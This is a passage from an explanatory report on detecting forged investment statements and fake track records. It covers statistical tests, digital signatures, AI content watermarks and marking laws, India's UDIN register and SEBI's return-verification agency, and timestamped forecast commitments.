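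An account statement has more arithmetic to check than a receipt, because each balance depends on the one before it. A checker with a spreadsheet can catch a forger who changed one figure but not the ones that depend on it. This check won't catch a statement made by software that calculates every balance from invented trades, as a fake trading platform can.

Comparing a seller's documents can reveal forgeries that checking each one alone would miss. A seller who shows a brokerage statement should also have tax forms and trade confirmations that agree with it. Ren and colleagues' reviewers often missed contradictions of this kind, so a program that lists every name and account number could help. It would also raise false alarms, because honest people have several accounts, move house and receive statements that hide different digits of the same account number. Documents that agree may still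 be fake, since one forger could have made them all.

#### Comparing trades with the market

Market records can expose a forged statement because the forger does not control them. If a statement reports a share purchase at $41 on a day when the price ranged from $37 to $39, the purchase could not have been an ordinary market trade. Check Point caught the WhatsApp group's impossible Viatris trade this way. The test works on screenshots as well as PDFs and needs only free price data.

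Comparing reported prices with market prices mainly catches careless forgers. Most of Madoff's invented trades looked possible, although an expert working for the trustee who recovered money for his victims found some at prices outside the day's range. Morocoin allegedly displayed real crypto prices, so comparing them with those on a genuine exchange would have shown nothing wrong.

Trading volume can expose a forged trading record even when the prices in it are correct. Madoff claimed to protect his clients' shares with options that pay out when prices fall. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff, argued that the market did not have enough of these options to cover the sums involved. This check works against a fund that claims to manage billions, but it is little help with a forged retail account that shows a purchase of 100 shares, which would fit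 within almost any day's trading.

Nor can any market test show whose trades they were, so a genuine statement altered to carry another person's name passes it.

### Testing a series of returns

A checker without trade records may still have a list of monthly returns. Investigators have long searched such lists for patterns that honest investing rarely produces, including very few losses, unusually smooth returns and odd distributions of digits.

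#### Too few losing months

In a 2005 memo to the SEC, Markopolos pointed out that a fund invested with Madoff had lost money in only 7 of 174 months, which is strangely few. In a simple model where monthly returns follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a loss in any month is Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

An honest fund that earns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an average monthly return of about 0.83% and a monthly standard deviation of about 2.9%. It has about a 39% chance of losing money in a given month, so it should have about 67 losing months out of 174.

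If monthly returns followed a bell curve, a fund would need an average return about 1.75 times its standard deviation to lose money in only 4% of months. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of about 6, while the long-run ratio for US shares is well below 1. Real returns do not follow a bell curve exactly, but no reasonable adjustment closes that gap. The test worked on Madoff, but his fraud lasted another three years because the SEC did not act effectively on the warnings.

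#### Returns that are too smooth

Some managers hide bad months by spreading losses over time. Suppose a fund always reports the average of this month's true return and last month's. If the true returns are independent, the reported returns have a standard deviation 29% lower, and the correlation between consecutive months rises from zero to 0.5. This makes the fund look safer to investors, but a statistician can detect the correlation.

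Honest funds can also report smooth returns. The economists Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov argued in 2004 that this often happens because hedge funds own assets that rarely trade, so their managers have to estimate prices from old information. An investigator has to know what a fund owns before treating smoothness as a sign of fraud. Infrequent trading is a weak explanation for a fund that claims to trade shares in large companies, whose prices change throughout the trading day.

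Another sign is a gap just below zero in a fund's monthly returns. In a 2009 study of hedge funds, Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool found many more small gains than small losses. Managers may have reported small losses as small gains. Bollen and Pool later tested funds for suspicious patterns and found more of them in funds facing legal or regulatory charges than in other funds. Such patterns can help a regulator decide which funds to inspect first, though many honest funds will show one by chance.

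#### Odd digits

People who invent numbers tend to prefer some digits and avoid repeating others. If a fund reports monthly returns to two decimal places, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time, or about six times in 60 months. A statistician adds up (observed − 6)²/6 for the ten digits, and a total above 16.9 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. With 12 months of returns, each digit is expected only 1.2 times, and the test can detect almost nothing.

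Benford's law describes the first digits of many collections of figures that range from small to very large. The share starting with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The law may fit a ledger of trades worth between $50 and $500,000, but it does not fit the monthly returns of a steady fund, which may fall between 0.5% and 1.5% most of the time even when the figures are genuine.

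#### How an invented series can pass

Statistical tests can detect signs that people invented or manipulated figures, but a series copied from a real fund has no such signs. Rimar's advertised growth came from separate overseas entities. If those entities reported honestly, no test of the figures alone would have revealed that the growth wasn't Rimar's.

Software can also produce random returns with a realistic number of losses and no overused digits. This does not require generative AI, although AI makes such software easier to write for people who cannot program. Tests for too few losses or overused digits were more useful when fraudsters made up numbers by hand or removed the bad months. They may still catch many scammers, since a record with a normal share of losses is less attractive to investors.

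Most records in investment groups are also too short to test. In the example above, an honest fund with a 39% chance of a monthly loss has about a 5% chance of gaining six months in a row. Such a streak would look unusual, but among hundreds of honest funds it would happen many times.

### How often an alert is right

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how many of the documents it examines are forged. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements of a real detector. Suppose 1% of documents are forged, and a detector catches 90% of forgeries but wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents. Among 10,000 documents:

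| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are correct. A bank that rejected every flagged customer would turn away more than five honest people for each forger. But the detector would still help staff decide whom to check further, because they would investigate 585 files instead of 10,000 and miss only ten forgeries.

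The detectors that researchers have tested would often do worse. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the strongest detector caught 59% of fake documents when set to accept 95% of real ones. If 1% of documents were forged, about 11% of the documents it flagged would be forgeries.

The same calculation gives a different result for statements that strangers post in WhatsApp investment clubs. If 30% of such documents were forged, about 89% of the alerts from the detector in the table would be correct. But the detector would miss 300 forgeries in every 10,000 documents, and a customer who took a clean result as proof that a statement was genuine could lose all the money they invested.

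Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two would jointly flag 81 of the 100 forgeries in the table and about 25 genuine documents, so about 77% of the joint alerts would be right. But two detectors trained on similar photographs are likely to make the same mistakes, so combining a detector with an arithmetic check or a call to the bank should help more than adding a second detector.

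## Confirming a document with its issuer

A bank knows which statements it has sent, so anyone who can get an answer from the bank does not need to look for traces of editing. But banks usually will not discuss an account with a stranger unless the account holder consents. A seller of investment advice can refuse consent, or can offer to pass on the bank's reply, which could also be forged.

Professional auditors have sometimes relied on documents without confirming them with the issuer. When the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, €1.9 billion that it had supposedly kept in accounts in Asia was missing. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank to confirm that it held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

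A confirmation is useful only if it reaches the reader without passing through the seller, or if the reader can tell that nobody has changed it on the way. A digital signature lets the reader check for changes. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check against the file.

### How a signed PDF works

When a bank signs a PDF, its software first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The software then combines the hash with the bank's secret key, a very long number, to produce the signature, which it stores inside the PDF. The bank also gives everyone a public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot make one.

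The reader still has to know whose public key it is, because a forger can create a pair of keys in seconds. The PDF includes a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a named organisation. The makers of PDF software decide which authorities their programs accept.

When someone opens the statement, the program recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. It then checks that an accepted authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it.

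#### One changed balance

Suppose a statement contains only a closing balance of $52,000. A toy hash could multiply each digit by its position, add the results and take the remainder after dividing by 33. For 52000, this gives 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9.

The bank's secret key is 7 and its public key is 3. To sign, the bank raises the hash, 9, to the power of 7 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 9⁷ is 4,782,969, the signature is 15. To check the signature, a reader raises it to the power of 3, gets 3,375, and finds a remainder of 9, which matches the hash. This is RSA, a widely used signature method, with very small numbers.

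Now a forger changes the balance to $70,000 and leaves the signature alone:

| | Genuine file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Closing balance | $52,000 | $70,000 |
| Hash computed from the file | 9 | 7 |
| Hash recovered from the signature | 9 | 9 |
| Result | Match | Mismatch |

The forger would need the signature 28, because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7. Anyone could find it in this example by trying every number up to 33, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. With the toy hash, a balance of $90,000 also gives 9, so a forger could choose that figure and keep the bank's signature. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has published two different files that share one.

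#### What a screenshot loses

The signature applies only to the exact contents of the signed file. A screenshot is a new file with no signature or certificate, so screenshots of the $70,000 and $52,000 statements are equally impossible to check. Printing and scanning a statement has the same effect. So does blacking out an account number, so an honest seller who wants some privacy also loses the proof.

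A tick or handwritten name on the page of a PDF is only part of the image and proves nothing. The program's own signature panel shows the result of its signature check, but that has also been wrong. In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany made altered PDFs look validly signed in 21 of the 22 desktop programs they tested. They reported the flaws so that the makers could fix them.

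A valid signature also confirms only the signer's name. Someone who registered a company under a name like Fuller's "Digital Currency Capital Group" might well obtain a proper certificate for it. Many banks and brokers do not sign their monthly statements, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery.

### Proving what a broker's website displayed

Even if a broker doesn't sign its documents, some tools let customers prove what its website showed them. One of the best known is TLSNotary, an open-source project named after TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser.

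In an ordinary session, the browser checks the website's certificate and then agrees on secret keys with the website's server. These keys encrypt the traffic and produce a code for each message that exposes any change to it. Because the browser and the server hold the same keys, the customer could write a false page and compute a correct code for it. The customer can therefore trust the page but cannot prove anything about it to others.

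TLSNotary splits the customer's copy of the keys with a second party, the notary. If a key were the number 58, the customer might hold 21 and the notary 37. Together their computers carry out the browser's half of the session, and neither learns the other's share. The customer must lock in the server's encrypted reply before the notary reveals anything, so the customer can't invent a different reply afterwards. The notary signs a record of the session without having read the page. The customer can then show an investor selected parts, such as the name and the balance, with a proof that they belong to that record. The customer can hide the account number and the investor can still check the rest, which a signed PDF does not allow.

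The investor has to trust that the notary and the customer are not working together, because together they hold the whole key and could fabricate any page. Investors who run the notary software themselves avoid this risk, but they have to be online during the session. Similar products, often sold as "zkTLS", route the traffic through a relay or run the software in a protected chip, so their users have to trust the relay's operator or the chip's maker.

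None of these tools can tell a real broker from a fake one. Morocoin's servers could have supplied a flawless proof of a profit that never existed, so the investor has to recognise the web address and know that the broker behind it is genuine. A proof from a real broker can also mislead, because the seller can log in to a practice account, a friend's account, or the one good account out of ten. Above all, a "professor" whose followers accept screenshots has no reason to offer stronger evidence.

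### Labels on AI-made files

AI companies now work on the opposite problem. They mark what their own models produce with labels attached to the file and patterns hidden in the content.

The labels are called content credentials and follow C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A credential is a signed note in a file's metadata that records where the file came from and what has been done to it. Camera makers and editing programs use the same standard. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company attaches a credential to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, that its model Claude has made or processed. These credentials do not identify the user.

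Metadata is stored separately from an image's pixels, so it is easily lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among the ways a file can lose its credential. Anyone can check a file for a credential with the company's free tool, but an image that has been passed between a few phones may no longer have one.

#### How a watermark works

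A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID watermarks text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. In an image, it slightly changes the pixels in a way that a detector can recognise, and Google designed it to survive compression and cropping.

A text watermark is hidden in a language model's word choices. When two words would do equally well, the model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices match the key. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude.

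A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose a passage has 40 places where two words would serve equally well. An unedited watermarked passage matches the key at all 40. A person's own writing would match at about 20, and would match at all 40 about once in a trillion passages. If an editor rewrites half of the watermarked passage, it matches at about 30 places, and unmarked text would score that high about once in 900 passages. With only ten such places, unmarked text would match the key completely about once in 1,000 passages, so a review site that tested a million honest reviews of that length would wrongly accuse about 1,000 customers.

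Fake testimonials are often too short for that test. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, puts the limit for very short texts at 200 tokens, about 150 words. Bontcheva was answering complaints that watermarks make a model's writing worse, but Anthropic confirms that detection also works less well on small samples. The generated reviews in Meng and colleagues' experiment averaged less than half of Bontcheva's limit.

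Account statements are even harder to watermark. Anthropic explains that the watermark has no effect where only one word is right, and a column of balances that must add up leaves almost no free choices. A letter like the one Fuller allegedly wrote with ChatGPT leaves far more, because it is ordinary prose.

#### What a mark or its absence shows

A document without an AI mark may still be AI-generated. The forger may have used a model whose maker adds no marks, or may have rewritten the text. A false balance that someone typed into a trading app's database also carries no AI mark.

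An AI watermark does not show that a document is false. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people and only tidied by Claude could end up with an AI signature. Anthropic responds that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to detect. A translation does carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. An honest auditor's letter translated into English by Claude could therefore fail a test that a forgery written in English by a person would pass.

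Investors cannot run the watermark test for text themselves. Anthropic offers detection only to selected organisations, including regulators, police forces and fact-checkers, and its key works only on Claude's text. Detecting another company's watermark requires a different key.

### What the law requires of AI companies

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative models to mark the models' audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

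The code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It generally calls for combining several kinds of mark, which makes sense because a file can easily lose any one of them. Anthropic counted about 190 signatories in July and has since extended its marks to older Claude models.

Article 50(4) requires people who use these systems to label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty to label text does not apply when a person with legal responsibility for the publication has reviewed the text. A forged audit letter sent privately to one investor probably falls outside that duty, although the company whose model wrote it must still mark the text. A deepfake of a politician in an investment advertisement clearly needs a label, but a scammer is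 unlikely to add one.

California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect these marks and display the results, and requirements for makers of cameras and recorders begin a year later. The act does not cover text, so it applies to a generated picture of a trade confirmation but not to a generated auditor's letter.

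California has already amended the Transparency Act. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of AI laws that included SB 1000, which changes the act, according to CalMatters. The version of the bill that a California State Assembly committee analysed extended the act to generative AI systems of any size. TechInformed reported that the bill would also drop the requirement to offer users a visible label. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the laws in the package.

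These laws bind AI companies and platforms far more effectively than they bind forgers. They should make careless forgeries easier to catch, especially in advertisements on large platforms that have to read the marks, but they don't help with a screenshot sent in a private chat.

### India's register of accountants' documents

A reader can check a register kept by the accounting profession to see whether an accountant has recorded issuing a document, without having to work out how the document was made. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), the profession's statutory body, has run such a register since 2019, and each entry has a Unique Document Identification Number (UDIN).

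ICAI says it created the UDIN system because non-accountants were posing as members and forging members' signatures, in an explanation reprinted in Studycafe's *ICAI released revised FAQs on UDIN*. Accountants must obtain a UDIN for every certificate signed since 1 February 2019, whether on paper or online. The requirement also covers audits.

ICAI's *Addendum to FAQs on Unique Document Identification Number (UDIN), 5th Edition* explains how accountants obtain a number for a document. Only those who hold a full-time certificate of practice can do so. The accountant logs in to the UDIN site with a password and a one-time code, chooses the type of document, and enters the signing date, a short description and key figures. After a second one-time code, the site issues an 18-digit number with a QR code. The accountant prints the number on the document or writes it by hand beside the signature.

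Anyone can check a number without opening an account. The checker enters it on the institute's site with a name, mobile number and email address, confirms the last two with one-time codes, and then sees details of the registered document. A bank with many certificates can check up to ten numbers at once.

Suppose an accountant certifies that a trading account earned ₹800,000 last year and enters that figure in the register. A forger who changes the certificate to ₹8,000,000 but keeps its identifying number cannot change the register, so a reader who checks will see the lower figure. The same check works if the forger copies the number onto a different certificate. But a certificate's entry has only three fields for figures, two of them compulsory, so a forger could alter a figure that the accountant never entered.

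A UDIN gives a weaker guarantee than a digital signature, which covers every character of a document. But a UDIN can still be checked from a screenshot, a photocopy or a bad phone photograph, as long as the 18 digits are legible, which is a considerable advantage in a chat group.

Each check also sends the accountant an email and a text message with the checker's name and phone number. If an accountant issued a certificate for a loan application and a stranger in another city checks it, the accountant has reason to suspect misuse and can call the stranger. The drawback is that a dishonest accountant gets the same warning.

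#### How many numbers anyone checks

On 7 November 2025 ICAI (2025) reported that about 97.2 million UDINs had been issued and more than 32 million verified. About two-thirds had therefore never been verified. The institute does not break down the verified third, but many of those checks may have been automatic. The Indian tax authority's filing site, for example, compares five details with the register, including the accountant's membership number and the taxpayer's identity number, and rejects the UDIN if any of them differs. ICAI released its figures with an agreement to build a similar check into the Indian Army's supplier registration.

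By 11 December the total had passed 100 million. ICAI's president, Charanjot Singh Nanda, told reporters that the system had helped prevent potential fraud of ₹700–800 billion, roughly $8–9 billion. The agency report in Rediff Money's *ICAI* (2025) gives no basis for the estimate, which equals ₹7,000–8,000 for every number issued, including the majority that nobody checked. The register may have deterred some forgers, but the institute would need to publish its assumptions about how many, and how much they would have stolen, before anyone could judge the figure.

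A disciplinary case shows the risk of accepting accounts without asking for an identification number. Bidders for a contract to transport food grain in the Indian state of Punjab submitted accounts with the signature of an accountant from Shimla. The papers had no Unique Document Identification Number (UDIN) and no firm registration number. The accountant told the disciplinary committee of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI) that his signature had been forged and that the officials had accepted the papers without contacting him. He said he learned of the forgeries only in August 2022, during a police investigation, about two years after the date on some of the documents.

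The committee cleared him of that charge in November 2025. It relied on a forensic handwriting report and digitally signed copies of the accounts, which supported his claim that the ink signatures were not his. Officials should have rejected the forged papers at the start because they lacked a number. But the accountant admitted leaving the number off two genuine documents, which he blamed on technical problems, and said the officials had accepted those as well. If officials routinely accept papers without numbers, they cannot use a missing number to detect a forgery.

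### Registers in China and the United States

China's Finance Ministry runs a similar system. Accounting firms submit their audit reports to a ministry platform, which issues a code for each. Readers can check a report by scanning its QR code or entering its number on the platform. According to a standard note beside the code, it shows whether a licensed firm issued the report. It does not measure the quality of the audit.

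The main American registers list people and firms, not their documents. State boards list licensed accountants, and the SEC's adviser search shows what advisers have filed. A search is enough to expose an invented auditor, such as the two firms that the 38 advisers named, but it won't show whether a licensed firm signed the report an investor has received. Audit firms must file a form naming the partner responsible for each audit of a publicly traded company, and their regulator publishes it. There is no equivalent for the private funds and trading clubs in these scams.

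An American investor who wants to confirm a private fund's audit has to contact the audit firm, using a phone number from the state accountancy board's register or another independent source. The firm may decline to discuss a client without permission. A seller with a genuine audit can give that permission in a single email, so a seller's refusal to give it is a warning sign.

### False checking pages and dishonest issuers

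A QR code saves the reader from typing an address, but it also lets a forger send the reader to a copy of the official checking page, where every number brings up a reassuring result. Someone who invents an audit firm can also build a checking page for it. Readers avoid these fake pages if they type the register's address themselves or reach it through the regulator's own site. Newcomers who have never seen the real page are unlikely to notice a copy.

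A genuine register can also confirm a worthless document. *Jaipur CA faces FIR over Rs 23,956 Cr foreign remittances* (IANS, 2026) reports that India's Income Tax Department has accused a Jaipur accountant of issuing 3,168 certificates without adequate documents or checks. The certificates, which are used to support payments abroad, allegedly helped customers send nearly ₹240 billion out of the country over three financial years. The police have registered a case, and the allegations remain unproven.

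Taxscan's reprint of ICAI's rules specifically includes this form, 15CB, in the UDIN system. If the accountant followed the rules, anyone who checked one of the certificates would have found a valid entry by a real member of the profession. Police have registered similar cases in Mumbai (Apraj, 2026, *Mumbai Crime*) and in Pune, where two accountants were accused of preparing fake documents and audit reports (Shukla, 2026, *Pune*).

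The register may still help investigators in such cases, because it shows how much one person signs, which a customer checking a single number does not see. The Jaipur total is more than 1,000 certificates a year, or about four every working day, on top of any other work. ICAI plans to limit how many numbers an accountant can obtain for tax audits.

When the issuer is the fraudster, only someone else who should hold the same information can contradict the document. Madoff's firm would have confirmed any statement it had issued, but shares his clients owned should have appeared at the Depository Trust Company, the central depository for US securities. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC staff his account number there. He later told the agency's inspector general that he had expected them to call the depository the following Monday and expose him, and was astonished when they did not.

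## Timestamped and independently verified track records

A bank can confirm what an account held last month, but no outside institution routinely records the forecasts that advisers make. Someone who claims to have predicted a crash may have written the prediction afterward. To judge a record of forecasts, a customer needs to know when the adviser made each one and how many others the adviser made. Cryptography can largely establish when a forecast was made, but it reveals much less about how many others there were.

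### Committing to a forecast

Social media platforms date every post, but an adviser who posts forecasts there can delete the bad ones, and one who sells forecasts doesn't want to give them away. To keep a forecast private until the event has passed, the adviser can write it in a file, compute the file's hash and publish only the hash. After the event, the adviser releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

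A reader can work out a short forecast from its published hash. If the file can contain only "up" or "down", for example, the reader can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the adviser adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and releases the number with the forecast.

The adviser could still lie about when the hash went online, so somebody else has to vouch for the date. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the adviser's software sends the hash to a company called a time-stamping authority. The authority, which never sees the forecast, adds the current time, signs the hash and time together and returns the result, called a trusted timestamp. If the authority is on the EU's list of approved providers, EU law presumes that its timestamps are accurate.

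The customer still has to trust the authority, which could sign a false time or have its secret key stolen. In 1991, Bellcore researchers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed including in each new timestamp a hash of the previous one, possibly another customer's. To backdate a document, the service would then have to redo every later timestamp, including those that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, began printing a hash of its records in the *New York Times* in 1995, so anyone rewriting those records would also have to alter old copies of the newspaper.

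The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin cites Haber and Stornetta's work three times, and Bitcoin's public ledger is also a chain of hashes, stored on thousands of computers. OpenTimestamps, a free service launched by the programmer Peter Todd in 2016, uses that ledger in place of the newspaper. It hashes users' hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results until one hash remains, and writes that hash into a Bitcoin transaction. If 1,024 people timestamp one file each, each person needs only ten other hashes to prove that their file contributed to the final one. Bitcoin's rules tolerate clock errors of up to about two hours, so the method suits a monthly forecast better than a prediction of this afternoon's price.

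#### Three forecasts in a chain

An adviser can also chain forecasts together, as Haber and Stornetta chained timestamps. Suppose an adviser forecasts a share's closing price at the end of January, February and March. At the start of each month the adviser multiplies the forecast by 7, a secret random number by 5 and the previous month's hash by 3, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. This toy hash stands in for SHA-256:

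| Month | Forecast | Random number | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $41 | 17 | 0 | 69 |
| February | $38 | 52 | 69 | 26 |
| March | $45 | 8 | 26 | 29 |

The adviser timestamps the hashes 69, 26 and 29 as they appear, and reveals each forecast and random number when the month ends. The share closes at $42, $44 and $46, so the February forecast was poor. If the adviser later claims to have forecast $44 for February, a customer who repeats the calculation gets 68 instead of 26 for February and 54 instead of 29 for March. Deleting February would also be detectable, because the March hash would become 57.

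As in the bank statement example, the toy hash is easy to break, because a $44 forecast with a random number of 84 also produces 26. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

The chain proves that each forecast existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, which exposes some common tricks. *The Death of the "Screenshot Track Record"* (2026), a post from NISM, the training institute that India's securities regulator founded, gives the example of a strategy designed in 2026 and advertised as having returned 47% a year since 2021. The designer tested it on old prices, already knowing how they had moved. Such a strategy could have no timestamps from before 2026. The post also describes advisers who compare themselves with whichever share index did worse that year. An adviser who names the index in the timestamped file can't switch later.

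The chain does not prove that anyone traded on the forecasts. It also does not prove that the adviser wrote them, since anyone can hash a copy of somebody else's work. The adviser could also keep a second chain with the opposite forecasts and show customers only the better one.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

Selective disclosure means showing only the successful part of a larger set of real results. It can produce an impressive record without any forgery.

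In a trick that statisticians call the Baltimore stockbroker, a seller contacts 1,024 people, tells half that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall, then drops the 512 who received the wrong forecast. The seller splits the remaining people in the same way each week. After ten rounds, one person has seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and the seller has sent 2,046 messages. The seller can also stop after five rounds, when 32 people have each seen five correct forecasts and some may be ready to pay.

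Timestamps on the messages would not help these people, because every forecast arrived before the event. To detect the trick, they would have to discover that other people received the opposite forecast. The trick would fail if the seller had to commit to all forecasts in one public place, where everyone could see the opposing forecasts.

If a seller runs 1,024 accounts that guess independently, each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing ten coin flips correctly. The chance that every account fails is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one perfect record is about 63%. With about 2,360 accounts, that chance rises to 90%.

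Longer records are much harder to produce this way. The seller would need over a million accounts for a 63% chance that at least one guesses 20 coin flips in a row correctly. But market forecasts are often easier than coin flips. If a share index rises in 60% of months, an account that always forecasts a rise has a 0.6% chance of being right ten months in a row, about six times the chance of guessing ten coin flips correctly.

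#### The best of a thousand strategies

Advisers more often advertise returns than counts of correct forecasts. Investors commonly judge returns by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose someone tests N strategies without skill for T years and shows only the best. The economists' and statisticians' usual approximation for its expected annual Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado applied to investment records in 2014, is:

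(1/√T) × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For 1,000 strategies over one year, the sum is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26, far above the long-run ratio for US shares.

| Strategies tried | Expected best ratio over one year | Over five years |
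|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

An unskilled strategy has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of reaching an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.26 over one year, so that result is strong evidence of skill if the adviser tried only one strategy, but it is no evidence of skill if the adviser tried a thousand.

The formula assumes that no strategy has skill, that the strategies are independent, and that returns roughly follow a bell curve. A thousand strategies that mostly hold the same shares behave like far fewer independent ones, so their best result would be lower. If the adviser computes the ratio from only 12 monthly returns, the expected best is higher than the table shows, because a few strategies will have had a year that was both good and unusually calm.

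Fund companies have legally selected winners in this way. Some start several small funds with their own money and open only the successful ones to the public. The economist Richard Evans found in 2010 that before opening, such funds beat others by 3.5 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk, but that the advantage disappeared once they opened.

#### What generated personas add

Software has long been able to guess for free, but making 1,024 accounts look like different people worth following was expensive. A generative model could do that work. The Cambodian network, for example, used ChatGPT to write its experts' biographies and messages. A seller could have every persona post dated forecasts, delete the accounts that guessed wrong and present the remaining account's genuine record, which would pass any test for forgery.

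None of the court filings described so far involves such a scheme. The defendants allegedly invented their results, which takes less time. But more demand for dated records would make selection more attractive to fraudsters, because they could still discard failed accounts even if timestamps stopped them from inventing old forecasts.

A customer can protect against discarded accounts by ignoring the past record and counting only forecasts made from now on. An unskilled persona has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right if each has even odds. This works only if the persona publishes the same forecasts to everyone. In the Baltimore stockbroker's trick, the broker sends different forecasts to different people, so the one person left at the end also sees ten new forecasts come true.

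### India's verification agency

India has built a public system that addresses both when a forecast was made and the omission of failed forecasts. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, used to ban registered investment advisers and research analysts from mentioning past performance in advertisements. Jain, a law student, argues in *From Prohibition to Verification*, a critique of the new system, that the ban left the field to unregistered influencers, who kept advertising unchecked results. Jain cites a 2025 SEBI survey in which 62% of prospective investors relied on influencers for guidance.

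SEBI's circular *Recognition and operationalization of Past Risk and Return Verification Agency (PaRRVA)* (4 April 2025) lets advisers and analysts advertise past results if a new agency has verified them. The same exception covers trading algorithms that brokers offer. The credit rating agency CARE Ratings verifies the results, and the National Stock Exchange (NSE) holds the data. SEBI (2026) announced that a pilot had begun on 8 December 2025 and that regular service would start on 4 May 2026.

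#### What advisers submit, and when

Advisers and analysts send the NSE their recommendations, either when they give them to clients or at the end of the day, depending on the type. The NSE also collects prices and other records from exchanges, clearing houses and depositories. It calculates returns and risks by a method that CARE sets and must publish. CARE is responsible for the result and displays it on its PaRRVA website. According to Business Standard's *Sebi nudges brokerage firms to join return verification platform* (2026), newcomers must first route their recommendations through the platform for a 90-day "cooling-off" period.

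The verified figure is the return a client would have earned by following the advice. Like a timestamped forecast, it does not show that anyone earned that return. SEBI requires a disclaimer that clients' actual returns may differ, and it bans claims about particular clients' results.

#### Whether an adviser can leave out failures

SEBI's rules ban selective display. An adviser who advertises one verified portfolio must also state how many portfolios the agency verified in that period and the range of their returns. Claims about single-share recommendations must cover all such recommendations, give the number and range of gains and losses, and not name a particular share. The figures must cover set periods, so advisers cannot choose a flattering start date. SEBI can take enforcement action against advisers who break these rules.

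These rules apply to the recommendations that the exchange receives. NISM's post describes the NSE as holding the "complete record", but the advisers supply it. SEBI requires them to send accurate and complete data but does not set out a procedure for comparing it with the messages that clients received. SEBI also requires a disclaimer that verification relies on submitted data and does not show that the adviser follows the rules.

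Early submission makes failures much harder to hide. NISM gives the example of an analyst who makes 100 recommendations, 50 of which lose money. If the analyst could drop 25 of the losing recommendations once the outcomes were known, the share without a loss would rise from 50% to 67%. An analyst who has to submit each recommendation before its outcome is known does not know which ones to drop.

Letting analysts submit recommendations at the end of the day could reopen this gap for trades that begin and end on the same day, because the analyst would already know the result. SEBI's circular does not list which recommendations may be submitted then. FintechBizNews' *Parrva’s Commercial Launch By NSE-Care Ratings* reports that the platform validates portfolios on the next trading day and checks same-day strategies after the day's trading, but not when it receives the recommendations. If end-of-day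 submission is allowed for same-day trades, SEBI could close the gap by requiring analysts to send a timestamped hash with each message to clients.

Clients may also expose omissions by complaining to SEBI when a losing recommendation they received is missing from the record. But few would notice, because the public figures combine all recommendations and don't list individual shares.

#### How an investor checks a figure

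Every advertisement with a verified figure must carry a link or QR code to the adviser's overall summary on CARE's site. Printed advertisements must include the summary itself. This lets investors see the adviser's bad results beside the good one, whereas a screenshot of a winning trade shows only the win. As with India's register of accountants' documents, finding the site independently is safer than following a link from the seller.

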